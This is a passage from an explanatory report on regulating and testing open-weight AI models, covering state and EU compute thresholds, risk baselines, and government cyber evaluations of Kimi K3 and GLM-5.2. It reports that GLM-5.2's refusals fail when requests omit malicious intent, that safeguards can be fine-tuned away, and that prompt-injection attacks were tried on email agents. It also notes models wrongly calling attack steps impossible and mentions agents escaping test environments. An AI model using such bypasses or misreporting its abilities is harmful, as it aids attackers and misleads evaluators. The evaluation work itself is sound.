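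A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers publish a simpler report. Both must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or much sooner if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

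SB 53 contains no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which plainly includes publishing the weights. Openness does affect one requirement. The framework must describe how the company secures its unreleased weights, which has no purpose for a model once its weights are public. The law gives California no power to stop a release.

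New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, requires them to publish safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million. New York's governor had the law amended to bring it close to California's, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

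Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). For an open model, an auditor could check how the developer decided to publish the weights. Both laws appear to cover open and closed models alike.

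The revenue test matters for open models because a fairly small company can publish a very capable one. A start-up with little revenue might train a model above the compute threshold and face only the lighter duties under California law, although its weights could cause as much harm as a large company's.

### China

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023. They cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its operator must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this includes public chatbots. An app that only calls a model that has already been filed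 usually goes through a lighter registration with a local office.

The filing duty thus depends more on offering a service than on releasing weights. Running a public chatbot on a model triggers a filing, but uploading the model's weights to a public site does not seem to do so by itself. A Chinese company that builds its chatbot on a downloaded American model would itself have to deal with the regulator.

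Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese regulation is unusually well developed for services hosted in China, especially on censorship and monitoring. But Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called both for open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable. The government could use legal or other means to stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. Webster infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, but thinks models with stronger hacking abilities could change their minds.

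TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, offers guidance aimed more directly at open models. As Tse and colleagues summarise it, TC260 wants developers to work more closely with open-source communities on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who has which security obligations. This is a recommendation and does not authorise publication. A developer that follows the advice on prohibited uses could lose the European exemption if it words the bans too broadly.

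### A worked example: Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, the American company led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, published the weights of its model Inkling on July 15, 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026) takes the model's details from the company's blog post. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only about 41 billion of them at a time on average. The company trained it on about 45 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which developers divide text, images, audio and video.

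An outsider can estimate the training compute with a common formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 is used because each parameter takes about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts the weights. For Inkling, 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion is about 1.11 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 11% above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a ninth of California's threshold.

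| Inputs | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 45 trillion tokens | 1.11 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 37 billion parameters, 45 trillion tokens | 0.999 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| 41 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 0.98 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| 975 billion parameters, 45 trillion tokens | 26.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

An error of about 10% in either input could change the European answer. Ordinary rounding of the published figures is too small to do this, but a different way of counting active parameters or tokens could. The last row shows a worse mistake, which is to apply the European Commission's formula for dense models to Inkling. Dense models use all their parameters on every token, so the Commission tells providers to enter the total number. For Inkling, this inflates the result almost 24 times and wrongly puts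 the model above California's threshold too.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a company whose true total was 1.11 × 10²⁵ could report 0.9 × 10²⁵ in good faith and stay below the threshold. But the EU total includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discarded. If the published token count leaves any of this out, Inkling's real figure is higher. The company's records could settle this, as could a separate estimate based on the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how fully the company used them.

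On the published figures, Inkling is presumed to pose systemic risk, so Thinking Machines would have to notify the Commission and carry out all the safety duties. It could reasonably contest the classification, because it acknowledges that Inkling is weaker than some of the most advanced closed models and the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. If it won, or if the true total was below 10²⁵, it would need only a copyright policy and a training summary, provided Inkling's open licence met the conditions. The company's paid fine-tuning service, Tinker, should not disqualify Inkling, because customers can use the weights without Tinker. California's frontier duties would not apply to Inkling either way, whatever the company's revenue.

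Such a small difference in compute indicates almost nothing about danger. Lawmakers use compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts and because it roughly tracks a model's size and the amount of data. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. A developer that distills a stronger model into a smaller one doesn't have to count the compute that went into the stronger model, so the smaller one can acquire dangerous skills while staying far below the threshold. Removing hacking material from the training data can make a model safer without changing its total compute much. Fine-tuning Inkling to stop refusing dangerous requests may make it considerably more dangerous while adding negligible compute.

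## Choosing what to compare the model with

Training compute is a poor guide to danger, so a reviewer has to test what the model can do and then decide what to compare the result with. An open model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks may help criminals a lot or hardly at all, depending on what they can already use.

### Marginal risk

The usual approach is to estimate marginal risk, as the NTIA did in its 2024 report. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out the idea five months earlier. It covers only how much open models add to the risk of intentional misuse, which leaves out accidents, such as an agent escaping its test environment.

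Kapoor and colleagues' method starts with a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst describes how serious the threat already is without open models and how society defends against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make it worse, considers how easily new defences could cope, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

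They also tried the method on two threats. They judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged that open models did add to the risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, amateurs could run it on a laptop, and developers could not enforce a ban. For software flaws, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not give attackers the advantage, so a reviewer in 2026 would have to redo that judgement.

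Marginal risk now helps determine how much scrutiny a release should get. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for an open model that surpasses the best closed ones, and would accept a simplified evaluation for a model well below that level. They also observe that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

Kapoor and colleagues warn that their method is not enough by itself to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of openness and covers only threats that someone has thought of.

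### The same result against four baselines

Suppose testers ask people with little hacking experience to break into a practice network, and 40% succeed with help from a new open model. All the figures here are invented.

| What the comparison group uses | Comparison group's success rate | Advantage of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only manuals and standard hacking tools | 5% | 35 points |
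| The same, plus a search engine | 12% | 28 points |
| The best existing open-weight model | 38% | 2 points |
| The best closed model, with its safeguards on | 15% | 25 points |

A newspaper could truthfully report that the model makes novices eight times as likely to succeed, and the model's developer could truthfully reply that the model adds almost nothing to what people can already download.

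A no-AI baseline is useful because it captures everything AI contributes and doesn't change when someone releases another model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from this baseline. Analysts first estimate each number in an attack scenario as if language models did not exist, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert opinion. They then estimate how much the models add. But this comparison gives the effect of AI in general, and a reviewer may want to know the effect of one release. Rare catastrophes also provide few past cases from which to estimate the baseline.

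A search engine is a sensible comparison when the worry is dangerous knowledge, since a model that explains how a disease spreads may only be repeating Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not give people significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. Those results apply to the models of that time. The comparison is less useful for agents. A search engine can't break into a network, so almost any competent hacking agent will beat it, and the result won't distinguish a mildly dangerous agent from a very dangerous one.

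Comparing the model with the best existing open-weight model comes closest to measuring what its release would change, because nobody can withdraw the older model. If the new model scores two points higher, blocking it would deprive the public of its benefits for little gain in safety. Thinking Machines chose this baseline for Inkling, though its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". Models with similar scores can also differ greatly in price, which matters to someone who wants to attack many targets.

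Comparing an open model with a closed model that has its safeguards on shows what a misuser gains from the weights being public. A closed model may be much better at hacking than an open one and still give a criminal less help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open model from Z.ai, the company that co-wrote Tse and colleagues' framework. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that a closed release is safe. If people can easily get around the closed model's safeguards, the 15% in the table is too low and the open model gives a misuser less extra help than it seems to.

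Real results can be just as ambiguous. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at the time but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. It was still a step forward for anyone limited to open models.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag at four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out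 a whole attack by itself, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

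On October 16, 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open model on Epoch's cyber index, which measures hacking ability, and that the best closed models had reached that score six to seven months earlier. A similar index that Epoch used in June combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit, meaning a working attack on a known flaw.

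The shortest of the three estimates is for general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that the company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

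Part of the difference comes from how AISI and Raschka count the lag. AISI compares release dates, while Raschka counts up to the day of the calculation and gets 93 days. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Under Raschka's method, it then grew by 29 days although neither model had changed, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears.

The estimates also concern different models. Moonshot reportedly cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its position on a general index is weak evidence of how well it can hack. Open models do not always lag further in hacking than in other skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking, so it lagged by about six months overall and about four in hacking.

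The choice of benchmark matters too. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compares results on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on benchmarks whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train for questions they have seen. Averages over longer periods are steadier than a figure for one model. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives an average lag of four months on Epoch's general index since January 2026.

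All these estimates leave out closed models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

### What the lag gives defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use this time by giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders and withholding it from the public. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could also build sophisticated attacks without human help, so the head start had lasted about five months.

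After a vulnerability is found, someone must still write a fix, distribute it and get people to install it. A hospital that can update its equipment only once a year would still be exposed after five months. Defenders who don't get early access have even less time.

A fix can also help attackers, since it shows them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. For flaws like these, the time defenders have depends on how quickly the update reaches users, regardless of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

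The lag does not guarantee defenders a warning period either. The closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI warned that its July estimate could not predict how soon open models would follow. A reviewer can still ask how much preparation time a particular release would take from defenders, which is little if the model only equals the best open one but may be months if it is well ahead.

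### When small increases add up

Marginal risk has a serious weakness as a rule for approving releases, because if each model need only be about as risky as the last, total risk can climb without any model failing the test. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call this a "slippery slope" and argue that developers must not approve an open release by comparing it with the previous one.

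An invented example shows how fast the increases compound. Set the risk from existing open models at 100, and let each new release carry up to 10% more risk than the one before:

risk after n releases = 100 × 1.1ⁿ

If every developer uses the full allowance, the next eight releases score 110, 121, 133, 146, 161, 177, 195 and 214. All eight pass, but the last is 2.1 times as risky as the starting point. A fixed limit of 150 would stop the fifth release.

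Real increases would be less regular, and better defences could offset some of them. But an ordinary study may not be able to detect a 10% rise, so each release could pass with a finding of no significant increase. The developer with the weakest safeguards can also lower the standard for everyone else, because its model becomes the new comparison. Comparison with the best closed models has a similar problem. As closed models improve, open models can become more dangerous every year and still qualify for lighter testing because they remain "well below" the closed ones.

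Defenders of marginal risk can reply that it correctly measures what one decision would change. Blocking the eighth release would avoid fewer than 20 of the 214 points, since the seventh is already public. This is a good reason to consider marginal risk in each decision, but the same reasoning would also justify the ninth release, so developers who foresee the whole sequence have to stop earlier.

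One remedy is to fix a limit in advance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they assess marginal risk. Raman and colleagues suggest adding a margin of safety, especially for open models, and setting the limit about halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also advise testers to consider whether the upper end of the uncertainty range, not just the average, falls below the limit.

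Such limits are hard to set. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a wide range instead of a clear line. There is also no obvious way to measure "halfway to an expert" in biology or hacking. Tse and colleagues point out that whether a model is tolerable may depend on how strong a society's defences are, so a fixed limit will sometimes be too strict or too lax. And if one developer publishes a model above the limit, its competitors will argue that holding back no longer achieves much.

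Tse and colleagues propose that developers periodically review whether cumulative growth in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release. This would catch a trend that separate assessments miss, but only after some of the models are public. Each developer would also have to judge growth that comes partly from other developers' models. The larger danger is that reviewers would raise the threshold because stronger models have become normal, and the original problem would return more slowly. To prevent this, reviewers could keep one baseline fixed, such as the estimate without AI or the best open model on a chosen date, and compare every new release with it as well as with the latest competitor.

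## Testing the model as its developer released it

The simplest test is to run the model as its developer released it, with its built-in refusals in place and no retraining. Two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, did this with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot had opened the model to users on July 16 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model as of June, but well behind the best closed American models.

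### Getting hold of the model

CAISI's earlier assessments of open models came too late to inform a release. It published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an older Moonshot model, in December 2025, five weeks after the model's release. The delay probably did little harm, because K2 Thinking solved only 40% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, no more than DeepSeek V3.1 and far fewer than GPT-5's 73.5%. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release. It published its Kimi K3 results four days before the deadline for releasing the weights.

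CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the agency normally tests an open model. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It avoided Z.ai's own service and warned that tests run through such a service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

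Kimi K3's weights were not yet public. The two agencies say that the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" restricted them to a selective set of hacking tests, but they do not describe the setup. If the model ran on servers that Moonshot controlled, Moonshot could have added filters or recorded the questions, and an agency would have good reason not to run its most sensitive tests there.

AISI said in July that it would run its usual tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were released. Its list of publications up to late October includes the joint assessment but no fuller evaluation of the model.

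### Browser flaws and a simulated company

The agencies reported results from two tests. One was ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Automatic checks award up to 16 points, which Lee and Brumley call flags:

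| Stage of the attack | Flags |
|---|---|
| Reaching the faulty code | 2 |
| Triggering the flaw | 3 |
| Gaining some control of memory inside V8's protective sandbox | 4 |
| Getting at memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| Taking over the program and running the attacker's own code | 2 |

The last flag, arbitrary code execution, matters most to a real attacker. The first two are easy, since the patch shows where the flaw is. A model that reached and triggered every flaw but got no further would earn 5 of the 16 flags each time, or 31%. A score of 32% therefore doesn't mean that a model is a third of the way to a working attack.

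The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and works through 32 steps, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine until it can take the company's data. Kimi K3 made ten attempts. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work.

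Both tests limit how much work a model can do. In the network test, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. ExploitBench normally allows 300 turns per flaw, where a turn is one round of thinking followed by one action. Lee and Brumley chose turns because a limit on money or time would penalise models that cost more or run on slower servers. The choice affects the ranking, because a model that thinks at length before each action does better, compared with other models, under a limit on turns than under a limit on tokens.

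The agencies turned off the closed American models' system-level safeguards so that filters would not hide the models' abilities. This makes the comparison of abilities fair, but it understates how much more useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal than a closed model whose filters the criminal would have to get past.

### The results

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
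| Flaws with code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | none reported | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the 76% and GLM-5.2's zero from the agencies' charts.

Kimi K3's average of 17 steps includes the one attempt that reached step 32, so the other nine averaged about 15. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The agencies concluded from the complete attack that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

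### What 400 points mean

The agencies also place each model on a single scale of hacking ability, on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI builds the scale with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, and finds the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. On the published scale, the relationship is:

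odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has odds of 1, which is a 50% chance. With 400 more points, its odds are 10 to 1, or 91%. The Decoder describes this as a tenfold jump in probability, but that would turn 50% into 500%. The change in probability depends on where the model starts:

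| Chance of solving the task | With 200 more points | With 400 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

A gap of 400 points therefore makes most difference on tasks of middling difficulty.

The scale simplifies hacking by treating it as one ability. In CAISI's July results, Claude Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57% to 41% but lost to it by 66% to 71% on CTF-Archive, a set of security puzzles. Kimi K3's position on the scale is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' positions are based on more kinds of task, so the agencies gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. But that margin cannot show whether Kimi K3 is much better or worse at other kinds of hacking than at attacking browsers.

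### How much ten attempts can prove

One success in ten attempts suggests a success rate of 10%, but the true rate could be very different. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. A model with a true rate of 45% would have about a 2.5% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts, and a model with a true rate of 0.3% would have about the same chance of succeeding at least once. Kimi K3's complete attack could therefore have been a rare success or something it can do nearly half the time.

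The best American models' results are also uncertain. Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which overlaps with Kimi K3's range. If two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as one success against six would happen about 6% of the time, and one against seven about 2% of the time. Kimi K3 is probably less reliable than the leaders. The large difference in the average step reached supports this, but the count of complete attacks would be weak evidence on its own.

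For code execution, zero successes in 41 does not mean that the rate is zero. The upper limit p solves this equation:

(1 − p)⁴¹ = 0.025

This gives p ≈ 8.6%. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who tried 20 similar flaws would have about an 83% chance of succeeding with at least one.

The calculation assumes that the 41 flaws are a random sample of a larger group, but Lee and Brumley did not choose them at random. They took them all from one heavily defended piece of software. Kimi K3's result on these 41 flaws was zero, and the 8.6% is a guess about other V8 flaws of the same kind. The test gives no figure for hospital software or home routers. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces CAISI's work on better statistics for AI testing, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may mix up different notions of performance and fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

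Confidence intervals also don't account for changes in how testers run and score a benchmark. CAISI's July 8 assessment gave GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment two weeks later gave the same model about 24% and did not explain the difference. The difference is too small to overturn Kimi K3's eight-point lead, but it is a sizeable part of that lead.

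A low success rate can still be dangerous because attackers can try again. If the true success rate is 10%, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token run in the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In a real company, though, each failed attempt might alert someone.

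The simulated network has nobody to alert, no defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also built in a path to the goal. A model would probably do worse against a well-defended company. AISI said in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, that it was adding active defences to its tests.

### Whether the testers got the most out of the model

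Critics of government testing say it does too little elicitation with unfamiliar models. Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of, which includes giving it suitable tools, enough time and instructions that work well for that model. Testers have spent years learning how to do this with Claude and GPT models, and a new Chinese model may need different methods. AISI acknowledged in July that it had made no such special effort with the open models it tested.

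*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) offers some evidence for the complaint. Lebovic, a security researcher, gave models ten break-in scenarios based on flaws found with colleagues in real systems, including one at a large American bank. The flaws were not public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. GLM 5.1 did better overall than Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later judged that even the newer GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and did worse in the simulated network.

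But the tasks differ, and that could explain much of the disagreement. Lee and Brumley found that on ExploitBench, GLM 5.1 gained control of memory inside the sandbox for 3 of the 41 flaws, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 10. A model may be good at breaking into websites but poor at attacking browsers. Lebovic also says that the ten scenarios do not represent the full range of a model's abilities.

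A November 2026 experiment gives stronger evidence that ordinary tests can miss a great deal. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) ran two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on ExploitBench. Under the benchmark's original rules, a run ends when the model replies without taking an action. More than 90% of runs under these rules ended this way, with most of the allowance unused, because the model had given up or reported that it was finished.

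Kang and colleagues then kept the models working for up to 2,000 turns and managed the long runs more carefully. They used the 21 flaws for which Mythos Preview had already achieved code execution. MiMo's score rose from 32.4% to 67.0% with no change to its weights. Under the original rules, neither model achieved code execution on any of the flaws. In the longer runs, MiMo achieved it on five (23.8%) and DeepSeek on two. The average run cost about $15 for MiMo and $3 for DeepSeek.

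The models' statements about their own limits were also sometimes wrong. In earlier runs where the models were only told to continue, Kang and colleagues looked for cases where a model's output called part of an attack impossible. DeepSeek later completed that part in 11% of these cases and MiMo in 14%.

Kimi K3's score might not double under the same treatment. Part of Kang and colleagues' gain came from prompting models to continue when they stopped early, and CAISI's version of ExploitBench already does this, at least as CAISI ran it for GLM-5.2. Kang and colleagues also selected easier flaws and tested only two models. Still, zero successes in 300 turns is weak evidence that a patient attacker would fail.

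Prompting does not help every model. In Lee and Brumley's tests, it raised the number of flaws GPT-5.5 used to gain control of memory inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, and Kimi K2.6's from none to three. Gemini 3.1 Pro's number fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. Testing every model the same way is fair in one sense, but the method may suit some models much better than others.

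The size of the token allowance also affects the score. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, and AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million. If a model's results are still rising when the tokens run out, its score is a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

A tight token limit can understate closed models too. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that newer ones usually reached higher scores when given many more tokens. A tight limit may hide more of the leading closed models' ability than of Kimi K3's. The critics have good reason to say that the tests understate open models, but that doesn't mean the gap between open and closed models is smaller than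 it looks.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve that shows how performance changes with computing power. A reviewer could use the low end to judge what an amateur might do with an open model, and the high end to judge what a well-funded group might do.

### Irregular's independent tests

The security company Irregular tested Kimi K3 on hardware it chose itself, using different tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that, of the open-weight models the company had evaluated, Kimi K3 was the first to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of attacks with many dependent stages. No publicly evaluated model had solved any of these challenges by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. Kimi K3 made some progress in FrontierCyber, where a model looks for new flaws in real software, but did not solve any of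 its challenges.

GLM-5.2 solved no challenges in either set. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) ranked the model's hacking ability near that of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 but judged it less reliable. GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack and then failed to finish it.

Irregular and the governments both rank Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and below the best closed models. This agreement makes it less likely that the ranking results from one benchmark or from Moonshot's hosting. Irregular did not publish success rates for these tests, so they do little to narrow the range from 0.3% to 45%. The company attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long tasks than to a lack of basic hacking knowledge. Because better elicitation can make a model more persistent, someone misusing the model may find this part of the gap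 easier to close than a lack of knowledge.

### GLM-5.2's safeguards

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was broader than its assessment of Kimi K3. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. The two models scored almost equally on public mathematics tests. The lag estimates also showed a larger gap on private tests than on public ones.

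CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards and found that refusals depended heavily on how CAISI phrased its requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 obviously malicious hacking requests CAISI wrote, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. But it never refused when given ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. An attacker could therefore get GLM-5.2's help by not stating a malicious purpose.

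On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how useful the model's help would be.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting attacks that endanger its own users. An agent that reads email may find and carry out instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open models but not as long as the American closed models.

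In its July 17 summary, CAISI (2026) cautioned that people who run their own copies can circumvent these safeguards. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained refusals in place. Its results therefore describe how easily a person can misuse the model through prompts alone, and CAISI calls them a lower bound.

### What the agencies could do with a bad result

A success in a test like this shows that the model can do at least that much, whatever later tests find. Kimi K3 has completed a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware has a model that can do it. A model that fails may still be capable of more than the test showed, as the longer runs by Kang and colleagues demonstrated.

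A low hacking score also doesn't establish that a model is safe to use. A bank that wants Kimi K3 to answer customers' emails needs to know whether it leaks account details or obeys instructions hidden in a message, and the bank would learn little about either from testing whether the model can exploit browser flaws.

If Kimi K3 had matched the leading American models, the agencies could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights. In the four days left before release, they could have asked Moonshot to wait and warned companies to install updates and check their networks. The warning could have gone through Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which works with AISI and advises businesses.

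Others would have had to take any stronger measures. The United States could restrict the use of a Chinese model, and the European Commission would soon be able to order a provider to reduce risks. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain should not copy an American ban, because doing so would most hurt British firms that cannot afford the largest American laboratories' fees. It cites an estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

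The joint assessment compares Kimi K3 with other models but gives no score at which either government would have acted, so officials who received a bad result would have had to spend some of those four days deciding whether it was bad enough to act on.

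## Testing the model with its safeguards removed

Prompting a released model gives only a lower bound on its worst behaviour. Testers cannot try every prompt, and people who have the weights can change the model itself, as *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) explains.

Worst-case fine-tuning gives a more realistic estimate of what a capable misuser could do with the model. Before the weights are public, evaluators fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as they can make it, keep that version private and measure what it can do.

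### Why safeguards hide more in larger models

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger ordinary safeguards conceal. They work at the research organisation FAR.AI, and their toolkit is free software that tests a model before and after removing its safeguards. They call the difference the safety gap and estimate each side of it with a simple product:

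effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking. The questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance changed enormously. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Applying those two rates to the smallest and largest models gives:

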